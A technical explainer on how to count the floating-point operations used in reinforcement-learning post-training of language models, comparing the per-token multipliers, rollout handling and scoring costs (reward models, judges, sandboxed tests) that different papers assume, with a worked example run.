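# Reporting the compute used in post-training of language and robot models

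## Post-training and the units in which computation is counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Developers and researchers often give a single FLOP figure for all of a model's training. What can a reader conclude from that figure about the model's reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model attempts tasks and its weights change according to how well the attempts score?

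A reported figure for training compute usually reveals little about post-training, and may leave that stage out altogether. According to *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of AI models, the main figure for training compute includes pre-training, while fine-tuning is recorded in a separate column. Even a separate total for post-training is of limited use. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) point out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that a total alone doesn't show how much of the computation generated attempts, how much judged them and how much updated the model.

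### The stages of training

A language model is first pre-trained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a freshly pre-trained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

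Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a judge prefers. The judge is a person or a smaller model that predicts what people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For mathematics or programming, the scorer can be an ordinary program that checks the result or runs the tests.

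Developers sometimes skip or repeat stages. Verma notes that work on reasoning and agents often omits preference tuning, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, twice each, to make its R1 model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company pre-trained a model on 30 trillion tokens, added 3.55 trillion in a "mid-training" phase that emphasised science, mathematics and code, and then began reinforcement learning without first showing the model any worked reasoning. The company then trained three specialist models (for scientific reasoning, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety) and consolidated them into one. The reinforcement learning behind a released model can therefore consist of several runs, and a single compute figure may not cover all of them.

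### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) calls the open-source standard. In a small experiment that shows how GRPO works, Shen, Li and colleagues trained language models on chess, with puzzles as the reinforcement learning tasks (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026).

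Each step starts with 256 puzzles. In the sampling stage, the policy (the model being trained) writes eight rollouts for each puzzle, or 2,048 in total. A rollout is one complete attempt, which here consists of some exploratory lines of play followed by the moves the policy chooses. The rollouts are then scored. In the chess runs, a simple rule gives a rollout 1 if every move matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Other runs may use a reward model (a separate network that scores rollouts), a language model acting as a judge, or an isolated computer environment that runs the policy's code against tests.

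For each group of eight rollouts, the system then subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's "advantage", which applies to every token in the rollout. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, although its rollouts took as much compute to generate as any others. This is common. In one run that Chen and colleagues measured, the policy solved 55% of the problems on every attempt.

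At the end of each step, the training program updates the weights. It passes the rollouts through the policy again, works out how each weight affected the probability of each token, and shifts the weights so that tokens from above-average rollouts become more likely. Standard GRPO also penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier policy, so the system must also run that copy on the rollouts. The new weights then go to the chips that do the sampling, and the next step begins. Shen and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 5,000 of these steps per model.

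Large systems often put sampling and updates on separate groups of chips. In one run by Chen and colleagues, 192 graphics processors (GPUs) did the sampling while 64 did the updates, and the sampling GPUs could receive new weights during a rollout.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is a second network that predicts, at each token, how much reward the policy will receive from that point on. PPO judges an attempt against this prediction rather than against other attempts in a group. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain that the critic, unlike a reward model, cannot stay frozen because it predicts the rewards of the current policy, which keeps changing. Since the critic is typically about as large as the policy, they describe it as doubling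 the computation of training.

GRPO removes the critic and saves the compute it would need. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, because the group has to be large enough to provide a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. The extra sampling can therefore use up some of the compute saved on updates. GRPO can still involve a reward model. The original GRPO experiments used one, as Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* to correct the misconception that GRPO eliminates it.

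### Why a training token costs six FLOP per parameter

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are entries in large matrices. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to process one token from input to output, which is called a forward pass. Generating or scoring text requires only forward passes.

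Learning also requires a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, clearly derives the compute this takes, and the derivation holds for any dense layer. The backward pass through a layer takes two matrix calculations. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need for their own backward calculations. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which is needed to update them. Each takes 2 FLOP per weight, the same as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 and the forward and backward passes together take 6.

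Multiply by the number of training tokens, D, and the result is the standard rule for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Applied to Microsoft's model, with 34.7 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, it gives about 6.2×10^24 FLOP for the main pre-training phase. The calculation uses active parameters because the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Using the full 962 billion parameters would overstate the computation by a factor of nearly 28.

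The rule is an approximation, and one of its omissions matters more now than it did in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues left out the attention compute that grows with text length, which is used to relate each token to earlier ones. This was reasonable for their models, which processed 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, the ratio of the omitted part to 2N is the text length divided by twelve times the model's internal width. For a model with a width of 4,096, that is 2% at 1,024 tokens and two-thirds at 32,768 tokens, about the maximum length in some of the reinforcement learning runs by Chen and colleagues. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-writing model, adds the attention term explicitly. Some newer designs shrink this term. In Microsoft's model, for example, five of every six attention layers cover only the previous 512 tokens. But for a conventional model that generates long rollouts,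 6N per token is too low.

### Estimating from the hardware

Where a developer has not published N and D, or the model is of an unusual kind, an outsider can start from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. Manufacturers publish this figure, usually in FLOP/s, a rate that is easily confused with FLOP, an amount of computation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves. It is always well below one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed training runs at 30–50%.

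Epoch AI's worked example is an OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s in the number format that Epoch AI assumes for the run, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The same run took 60,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for an hour. Developers often report GPU-hours because their own accounts already contain them. Wolfe, for instance, quotes 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed, which is easy to look up, and the utilisation, which only the developer knows.

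Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation often has to be guessed. These guesses are less accurate for reinforcement learning. In one run, Chen and colleagues measured 10.5% utilisation on the chips doing the updates, partly because those chips spent 30% of the time waiting for rollouts. Assuming the usual 30–50% would have overstated those chips' computation by a factor of about three to five.

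### Where the pre-training rule breaks down

The 6 × N × D rule suits pre-training because the text already exists. The training cluster uses no compute to generate or grade it, and the developer knows D before the run begins. Supervised fine-tuning on ready-made demonstrations is similar, and Shen and colleagues apply the same rule to it.

In reinforcement learning, the policy must first generate the tokens it will learn from, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on those tokens takes about 6 more. Shen and colleagues therefore count 8 FLOP per parameter per rollout token, or 10 where a reference model also runs, though other researchers differ on which steps to count. Scoring is even harder to fit into a formula with a single parameter count, N, because a reward model has its own parameter count and a program that compares two answers does almost no floating-point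 arithmetic.

The developer also no longer chooses D in advance, because the length of the policy's rollouts changes during training. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, tool calls rose from 20 to 51 per rollout, and responses also grew longer. Only a log kept during the run can supply the token count. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) bases its FLOP estimates on a log of response tokens recorded every ten updates.

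By the arithmetic above, sampling a token takes a third as many operations as learning from it, but Verma writes that rollouts account for most of the bill at scale. Both can be true of the same run because the bill depends on chip time, and a policy writes its rollouts one token after another, which uses chips far less efficiently than processing a finished text all at once.

Researchers need compute figures to compare methods fairly. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which tests a way of learning from earlier attempts at hard problems, plots each method against cumulative FLOP and includes the compute used to collect those attempts when a method collects them beforehand. Counting updates isn't enough, because two runs can have the same number of updates and still differ in total compute, as *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* points out. Other researchers want to know how to divide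 compute between stages of training. For the 20-million-parameter chess model of Shen and colleagues, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Forecasters relate training compute to benchmark scores, and Epoch AI also uses the scores to estimate the compute of models whose developers disclose little. If the compute totals omit reinforcement learning, forecasters will credit pre-training with some of the gains from reinforcement learning. Regulators need the figures because some rules impose duties on models above a set amount of training compute, and developers near that threshold need to know which operations to count.

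## Counting sampling and gradient updates

For a policy with N parameters, sampling a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it about 6N. A run may sample tokens that it never learns from, or learn from the same tokens several times, so each stage needs its own token count:

sampling compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens sampled

update compute ≈ 6 × N × tokens used in updates

*Reuse your FLOPs* applies these two formulas at every training step and adds up the results.

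The 6N for updates includes a second forward pass because the training program can't reuse the one from sampling. During sampling, the policy caches only what its attention layers need from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, and storing those for thousands of rollouts would take too much memory.

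### An example run

An invented run makes the different ways of counting easier to compare. A dense policy of 8 billion parameters (dense means that every parameter takes part in processing every token) trains with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Each step has 250 prompts, the policy writes 16 rollouts per prompt, and each rollout is 5,000 tokens long with its prompt. That comes to 4 million rollouts and 2×10^10 tokens. If the policy learns exactly once from everything it writes, then:

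sampling compute = 2 × (8×10^9) × (2×10^10) = 3.2×10^20 FLOP

update compute = 6 × (8×10^9) × (2×10^10) = 9.6×10^20 FLOP

Wilhelm and Kao describe this division with the update share, ρ, which is update compute divided by the sum of sampling, scoring and update compute, all measured in operations rather than chip time. When a simple program does the scoring, scoring compute is negligible, and ρ is 9.6 / 12.8 = 0.75. Model size and token count cancel out, so any run that trains once on whatever it samples has the same ρ.

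The example counts prompt tokens in both stages. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts them for updates but not for sampling, where it counts only the tokens the policy writes. By this count, its GRPO run with a 4-billion-parameter policy used 0.349×10^18 FLOP for sampling and 1.072×10^18 for updates. The resulting ρ of 0.754 implies that prompts made up only about 2% of the tokens, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters much more for agents, which may read far more tokens than they write.

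### Extra passes over the rollouts

Many runs process the rollouts more often than the basic formulas assume. Running GRPO's reference model over every rollout adds 2N FLOP per token, since the reference model has the same architecture as the policy. In the example run, that is another 3.2×10^20 FLOP. Some developers avoid this extra pass by dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as in the experiments in *Reuse your FLOPs*.

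PPO and GRPO can require another forward pass. They limit each update using the ratio between each token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the old policy, the version that generated the rollout. The sampling software already computed the old probabilities when it chose the tokens, but the training software often produces slightly different numbers from the same weights. Many systems therefore recompute the old probabilities with the training software before the first update, which adds another 2N FLOPs per token.

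With both passes, the count is 12N per token, and ρ becomes ambiguous because neither pass generates rollouts, scores them or changes the weights. The value of ρ is 6/12, or 0.5, if the passes are a separate category in the total, and 10/12, or 0.83, if they count as part of the updates. A published ρ therefore means little unless the developer says how it counted these passes. The example run's ρ of 0.75 assumes that it uses neither pass.

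If PPO's critic is as large as the policy, its forward and backward passes add 6N. If the system also runs the critic before the update to judge the rollouts, the critic adds 8N in total. The critic outputs only one number per token, but this saves almost no compute. Besta and colleagues count twice the model's width in FLOP per token for the output layer, which is about 8,000 for a width of 4,096. The rest of an 8-billion-parameter critic takes about 16 billion.

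Finally, the training program may train on the same rollouts more than once before the policy samples new ones. Each additional pass adds 6N per token. With two passes, the example run needs 14N per token, or 2.24×10^21 FLOP in total, and its ρ rises to 0.86. Readers can't infer the number of passes from the number of weight updates, because a program that splits a batch in two and updates the weights after each half makes two updates but processes each token only once.

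### How published papers count

Researchers include different passes in their compute counts, partly because their runs differ and partly because their conventions differ. *Planner-R1* (2025), which trains agents to plan trips, counts only updates, at 6N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* counts 8N for sampling and updates. Shen and colleagues count 10N because their chess runs use a reference model.

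Two papers reach 10N by counting a different set of passes. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses no reference model in its GRPO runs but recomputes the old probabilities. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts GRPO the same way and compares it with a method in which a larger teacher model also reads the rollouts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 10N with a reference model and 12N if the old probabilities also need a separate pass.

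*Neural Thickets* (2026) also arrives at 8N for GRPO, but its terms differ from those of the usual 8N: 2N for a forward pass of the policy, 2N for the reference model and 4N for the policy's backward pass. The policy has to run forward once to generate the rollouts and again to train on them, but the sum includes only one of these passes, so the full count for such a run is 10N. The paper's figure of 14N for PPO adds 6N for the critic and omits the same pass, so it should be at least 16N.

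| FLOP per parameter per token | Passes included | Example run (FLOP) | Where used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Updates | 9.6×10^20 | *Planner-R1* |
| 8 | Sampling, updates | 1.28×10^21 | *Reuse your FLOPs*, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* |
| 8 | One policy forward pass, reference model, policy backward pass | 1.28×10^21 | *Neural Thickets*, for GRPO |
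| 10 | Sampling, reference model, updates | 1.60×10^21 | Shen and colleagues |
| 10 | Sampling, recomputed probabilities, updates | 1.60×10^21 | *A Model Can Help Itself*, *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* |
| 12 | Sampling, reference model, recomputed probabilities, updates | 1.92×10^21 | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* |
| 14 | As in the second row for 8, plus the critic's forward and backward passes | 2.24×10^21 | *Neural Thickets*, for PPO |

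For GRPO, then, the example run's total can range from 9.6×10^20 to 1.92×10^21 FLOP before any scoring. Part of that range comes from real differences in the work done and the rest from differences in how the work is counted. Readers can't separate the two from the multiplier alone.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses the same counts of 8N and 14N as *Neural Thickets*, so it omits the same pass. The method it tests has no backward pass. It makes small random changes to the weights, tries out each altered model, and moves the weights towards the changes that worked. Each trial takes one forward pass. The paper compares 32 trials per prompt with 8 GRPO rollouts, on the grounds that a GRPO rollout takes four times as much compute as a trial. With the missing pass included, it takes five times as much. GRPO therefore had about 25% more compute than the comparison assumes, which makes the new method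 look worse than it should.

A compute estimate needs an accurate token count as well as an accurate per-token multiplier. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, a round of GRPO on one 7-billion-parameter model took 8.9 times as much compute as a round of the paper's own method. GRPO needs 10N per token and the paper's method needs 8N, which accounts for a factor of only 1.25. The remaining factor of about seven comes from the number of tokens.

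### Discarded and replayed rollouts

A single multiplier works only if the policy samples and trains on the same tokens. Often it doesn't. If a run trains on a fraction u of the tokens it samples, then

ρ = 6u / (2 + 6u)

If the example run discards half its rollouts before the update, sampling still takes 3.2×10^20 FLOP, but updates fall to 4.8×10^20 and ρ falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If the developer instead samples twice as many rollouts to keep each update full size, ρ is again 0.6, but the total is 1.6×10^21 rather than 8×10^20. Generating the discarded rollouts uses compute whether or not legal thresholds count it.

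*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes a far more lopsided run, which trained an 8.19-billion-parameter policy as a customer service agent on tasks of up to 100 turns. Over 50 steps, the policy sampled 2.49 billion tokens and trained on 0.108 billion. The formulas give 4.1×10^19 FLOP for sampling and 5.3×10^18 for updates, so ρ is about 0.11. Counting only updates would miss 89% of the total, while multiplying all the sampled tokens by 8N would overstate the total by a factor of 3.5.

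Discarding explains only part of that gap. The training program drops every group whose 16 rollouts all have the same score, and it keeps between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each step. This can reduce the number of tokens by a factor of 2.5 at most, but the gap is 23-fold. The rest probably comes from rereading, because an agent runs the model again at every turn and the sampling figure includes text the model reads as well as text it writes. Sampling works out at about 156,000 tokens per rollout, against 17,000 at most in training. If the system kept its cache between turns, it wouldn't have to process the earlier conversation again, and the true sampling compute would be much lower than the formula's estimate. Outsiders can't settle this unless agent developers report how many tokens came from the cache.

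Because sampling took most of the run's compute, Gill and colleagues trained a small model to predict partway through a rollout whether it would succeed, and stopped rollouts whose outcome seemed clear. This cut total FLOP by up to 47.3% while the success rate stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO. However, the version with that saving relied on 16 rollouts per task collected beforehand, or 1,184 for the 74 training tasks, which the formula doesn't count. Including them would probably shrink the saving only a little, since the run itself used 16,000 rollouts.

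Other programs keep rollouts that cannot change the policy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* leaves failed attempts in the batch with a weight of zero, so a program that processes the whole batch still uses 6N per token on them. Dropping these attempts beforehand would save that compute without changing what the policy learns, provided the program still counted their tokens when it averaged the loss. The paper's 8N count also leaves out rollouts that training never used and work lost when a run restarted.

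Replay instead raises ρ, because the system trains again on stored rollouts, which takes compute for the update but not for new sampling. If half the rollouts in each of the example run's updates came from storage, sampling would fall to 1.6×10^20 FLOP while updates stayed at 9.6×10^20, and ρ would rise to 0.86. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) compares replay with ordinary GRPO on update compute alone. This understates replay's advantage, because replay also samples fewer tokens, but leaving out sampling would make many other comparisons misleading.

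### Work done before training begins

Some sampling happens before the first gradient update and is easy to leave out of the compute total. In rejection sampling, a model attempts a problem until it produces a correct solution, and the developer keeps only that solution. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts 2N FLOPs per token for every attempt, including the failures. A problem that the model solves with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average.

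On hard problems, sampling can take far more compute than fine-tuning. With the example run's policy and rollout length, one attempt takes 8×10^13 FLOP. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, collecting one solution for each of 1,000 problems takes 8×10^19 FLOP, a quarter of the compute the whole example run uses for sampling. Supervised fine-tuning on the 1,000 accepted solutions then takes 2.4×10^17 FLOP. A developer who counted only the fine-tuning, using the 6 × N × D rule from pre-training, would report 0.3% of the computation.

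Choosing which prompts to train on can also take a lot of compute. *sGPO* (2026) has the policy attempt every candidate prompt eight times before training to find out which ones are useful. If the example run did this for 250,000 different prompts, the attempts would take 1.6×10^20 FLOP, half as much as its sampling. *sGPO* argues that this profiling takes little compute because it uses 2N FLOP per token, compared with 12N in training. But the training passes it lists (sampling, reference model and update) add up to 10N, and the other 2N seems to be an allowance for software overhead. Such overhead is a reason to measure chip time as well, but it shouldn't be added to the FLOP count because it isn't arithmetic that a chip performed.

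GradAlign, a method that chooses prompts by comparing their gradients with those of a validation set, has an overhead of 65%. The overhead is high because computing gradients requires backward passes as well as rollouts. If the overhead were also 65% of the example run's operations, selection would add 8.3×10^20 FLOP, more than 2.5 times the run's sampling compute. A report that starts counting at the first weight update would omit the compute used for selection.

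### Which parameters count as N

Many developers don't train all of a policy's weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original matrices and add a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. They train only the thin matrices, which together are called an adapter. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA worked as well as training all the weights in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even with the smallest possible adapter. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that adapter has about 3 million parameters.

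Training only 3 million adapter parameters still takes about two-thirds of the usual update compute. For each token, the forward pass through the frozen weights takes 2N FLOPs, and backpropagating the error through the frozen layers to reach adapters in earlier layers takes another 2N. The only large reduction comes from not calculating how each frozen weight should change, which would have taken a further 2N. The update therefore takes a little over 4N instead of 6N, in line with the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the Thinking Machines results.

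LoRA doesn't reduce the compute used for sampling, so that 67% doesn't apply to a whole reinforcement learning run. In the example run, updates would fall to 6.4×10^20 FLOP and the total to 9.6×10^20 FLOP, which is 75% of the original, and ρ would be 0.67.

Wilhelm and Kao instead multiply the update compute by 0.85 + 0.15f, where f is the adapter's parameter count as a share of the policy's. With a tiny adapter, the update takes 5.1N and ρ is 0.72. This matches the values of 0.719 and 0.720 that they report for runs scored by simple rules, which suggests that they also start from 2N and 6N. The 0.85 is their own allowance for work that depends on the frozen weights, and it is noticeably higher than the two-thirds that follows from the arithmetic. Gill and colleagues also trained an adapter but counted the full 6N. Counting 4N instead would lower the update share in their run from 11% to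 8%.

A loose definition of N can cause a much larger error than these differences. *Reuse your FLOPs* defines N as the number of trainable parameters, which works when a developer trains the whole model. For the example run with a 3-million-parameter adapter, this definition would give 4.8×10^17 FLOP, which is 2,000 times too low.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, as in pre-training. Using the full parameter count would inflate the compute for sampling and updates by the same factor and leave ρ unchanged, so the error can go unnoticed in a report that gives only percentages.

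Researchers also disagree about whether N should include the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* leaves it out because the model looks up an entry in the table rather than multiplying by it. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the table holds about 0.6 billion parameters, so the choice changes the total by several per cent.

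### Long rollouts

Like the pre-training rule, both formulas leave out the attention compute that grows with text length. *CFA* (2026) includes it by adding up the operations in each layer. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a text of 2,048 tokens, it calculates 33.47×10^12 FLOP per forward pass, or 16.3 billion FLOP per token. This is very close to 2N, and attention to other tokens makes up about 7% of the total.

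The formula in *CFA* assumes that each token attends to the whole text. A token attends only to those before it, which is about half the text on average, so a stricter count would halve the attention term. The model has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, so on the stricter count attention would add about 9% to the example run at 5,000 tokens per rollout, bringing its total to 1.4×10^21 FLOP. Gill and colleagues put agents' sessions at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. At 100,000 tokens, attention would take nearly twice as much compute as everything in 2N.

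The attention term increases the compute of the forward and backward passes by the same proportion, so it raises the total without changing ρ much, provided that the discarded rollouts are about as long as the others. If the longest rollouts fail and are discarded, sampling's share of the compute is larger than token counts alone would give. Mixture-of-experts models need more care because the attention term is larger relative to 2N. Their active parameter count is low, but the attention term depends on the number and width of the layers.

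### AlphaGo Zero

Sampling a token from a language model usually means running the policy once. When a system searches before it acts, sampling uses much more compute relative to gradient updates. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned Go entirely from games against itself, explored 1,600 possible continuations before each move, and each required a forward pass through its neural network.

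The network applies the same weights at all 361 points of the board, so a forward pass takes about 361 × 2N FLOP. For the larger version of the program, with about 47 million weights, that is about 3.4×10^10 FLOP. Choosing one self-play move took about 1,600 forward passes, or 5.4×10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting position took a forward and a backward pass, or about 10^11 FLOP. If the program trained on each position once, ρ was roughly 0.002. Estimating self-play compute from the update compute, using the usual 2-to-6 ratio, would have given a figure 1,600 times too low.

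## Counting the cost of scoring: reward models, judges and tests

The example run takes 1.28×10^21 FLOP when a short program checks the answers. If a large language model judges the rollouts instead, scoring can take as much compute as sampling and updates combined, or several times more.

When the scorer is a neural network with R parameters,

scoring compute ≈ 2 × R × tokens the scorer processes

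Scoring with a reward model or judge takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, as sampling does, but the scorer's token count has to be logged separately from the policy's. This is because some scorers process only the final answer, while others process the whole rollout together with a long marking guide, sometimes more than once.

### Rules and tests

The simplest scorer compares the policy's final answer with a known one. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in one training stage, scoring took 0.003 hours (about 11 seconds) over 150 steps, while generating the rollouts took about an hour. Scoring formulas that do more arithmetic still take little time. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) compares 12 numerical predictions per prompt with one another, which takes 83 milliseconds of a 208-second training step. A FLOP count can safely leave out scorers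 like these.

Tests of code are harder to classify. They run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and mostly on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than GPUs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox system at DeepSeek in which one unit has about 160 CPU machines, with 30,000 cores in total, and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

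FLOP is a poor measure of this work because test programs mostly move data, compare values and wait for files. At roughly 10^11 FLOP per second per core, the 30,000 cores together would have the peak speed of about three H100 GPUs, so even a complete count of their arithmetic would hardly change a training total.

The money and time spent on running tests are easier to measure. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 122 training runs for coding agents at Amazon, which used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. It estimates that for most of these runs, the sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. The delays were more serious. In the rollouts that held up the training program, running the tests accounted for 8–11% of the time per step with one set of tests and 38% with two. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that testing took little time on average but occasionally caused long delays.

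Sampling also uses sandboxes, because a coding agent needs somewhere to edit files and run commands. Amazon's system uses one sandbox for the agent's session and another for the tests, so its operators can measure the compute used by each separately. A developer who runs both in the same sandbox would have to log when the session ended and the tests began.

Sandboxes usually do little arithmetic, but DeepSeek's system can reserve a whole GPU to test GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations. Leaving these tests out of a FLOP count is harder to justify because they use the same kind of chip as training.

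### Reward models

A standard reward model reads the finished rollout once and outputs a single number. This takes far less time than generating the rollout with a policy of the same size, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* points out, but it uses the same number of operations. With a reward model as large as the policy, the example run would use 3.2×10^20 FLOP for scoring, as much as for sampling, and ρ would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. A reward model three times the policy's size would use as many FLOP as the updates.

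A process reward model scores each step of a rollout. It can do this in a single pass if it outputs a score at the end of each step. If the program instead resubmits the text after every step, the compute rises quickly. For a rollout with ten equal steps, the model processes 5.5 times as many tokens, unless it caches the ones it has already processed.

Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Their formula counts 2 × (N + R) for each rollout token, so it assumes one pass by each model. With their allowance for adapters, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.43, close to the 0.44 they report. They also report a ρ of 0.45 for a substitute scorer they describe as inexpensive. By their formula, that value implies a scoring model of more than 6 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with their description.

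### Judge models

A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to assess rollouts. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter judge reads every token of the example run once and replies with a single word:

scoring compute = 2 × (32×10^9) × (2×10^10) = 1.28×10^21 FLOP

This is a third more than the compute used for the updates, and it doubles the run's total to 2.56×10^21 FLOP. The compute for the updates hasn't changed, but ρ falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

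If the judge also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each rollout, that adds 2.56×10^20 FLOP, a fifth of the compute needed to read the 5,000-token rollouts. Repeating the judgement adds more compute if the judge rereads the rollout each time, so three one-word judgements take three times the compute of one. If the system caches the rollout after the first reading, only the writing has to be repeated.

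| Scorer in the example run | Scoring (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer rule | almost 0 | 1.28×10^21 | 0.75 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 3.2×10^20 | 1.60×10^21 | 0.60 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, one-word reply | 1.28×10^21 | 2.56×10^21 | 0.375 |
| Same judge, writing 1,000 tokens | 1.54×10^21 | 2.82×10^21 | 0.34 |
| Three judgements of 1,000 tokens, rollout cached | 2.05×10^21 | 3.33×10^21 | 0.29 |
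| Three one-word judgements, no cache | 3.84×10^21 | 5.12×10^21 | 0.19 |
| Three judgements of 1,000 tokens, no cache | 4.61×10^21 | 5.89×10^21 | 0.16 |

Several judgements per rollout are common because many judges use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the judge processes the same answer once for every criterion, each time generating a single token from which the program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four criteria into each call and lets the judge generate up to 1,024 tokens. The first paper gives the judge one GPU in three, and the second gives it one machine in eight. These fractions don't measure the judge's share of the computation, which depends on how busy each chip was.

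Training time can also understate the compute a judge uses. *RRC* (2026) reports only a moderate increase in training time when its judge votes eight times on each answer. Its system runs the scoring and the updates at the same time, which shortens the run but doesn't remove any operations.

### When scoring dominates a run

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas for solving hard mathematics problems. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model then tried to solve the problems using those ideas, and the smaller model's reward depended on how often the larger one succeeded. For each problem, the smaller model wrote eight lists of ideas and the larger model made 128 attempts per list, so a judge had to mark 1,024 solutions.

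Scoring took more than 90% of a typical 413-second training step. This included about 300 seconds for the larger model to write solutions and about 85 seconds for the judge to mark them. Writing the ideas took 18 seconds and updating the policy about 10.

Its share of the operations was probably even higher. The average text lengths that Labiad and colleagues give for the finished system imply about 7×10^16 FLOP per problem for the 1,024 solutions, and about 5×10^14 for sampling and updating the policy. That puts ρ below 0.01, even without counting the judge's work. An estimate based only on the policy's size and token count would therefore miss about 99% of the run's computation.

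The solutions belong under scoring because the model that writes them isn't being trained and they are used only to produce a reward, even though a language model generates them one token at a time, as in sampling. Counting them as sampling wouldn't change ρ, since the total includes them either way, but it would make the run look very different in the published breakdown.

The scorer can also be an agent. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model called Faraday to reproduce figures from scientific papers. The judge was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It had up to ten minutes per rollout to inspect Faraday's files and could rerun the code.

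For most of training, Codex judged each rollout once. From step 491 of 659, it judged each one three times and training used the average score, because single judgements were too noisy. With 80 rollouts per step, this raised the number of judging sessions per step from 80 to 240, or up to 40 hours of judging. The last quarter of the steps accounted for about half of the run's judging sessions. A report that gave only the initial or only the final setting would therefore badly misstate the total.

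### Tools used inside rollouts

Faraday could also call Codex as a tool while it worked, first with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and later with GPT-5.5. The compute for these calls counts as sampling because it helps produce the rollout. The standard formula for sampling multiplies the policy's parameters by the policy's tokens, so it leaves these calls out.

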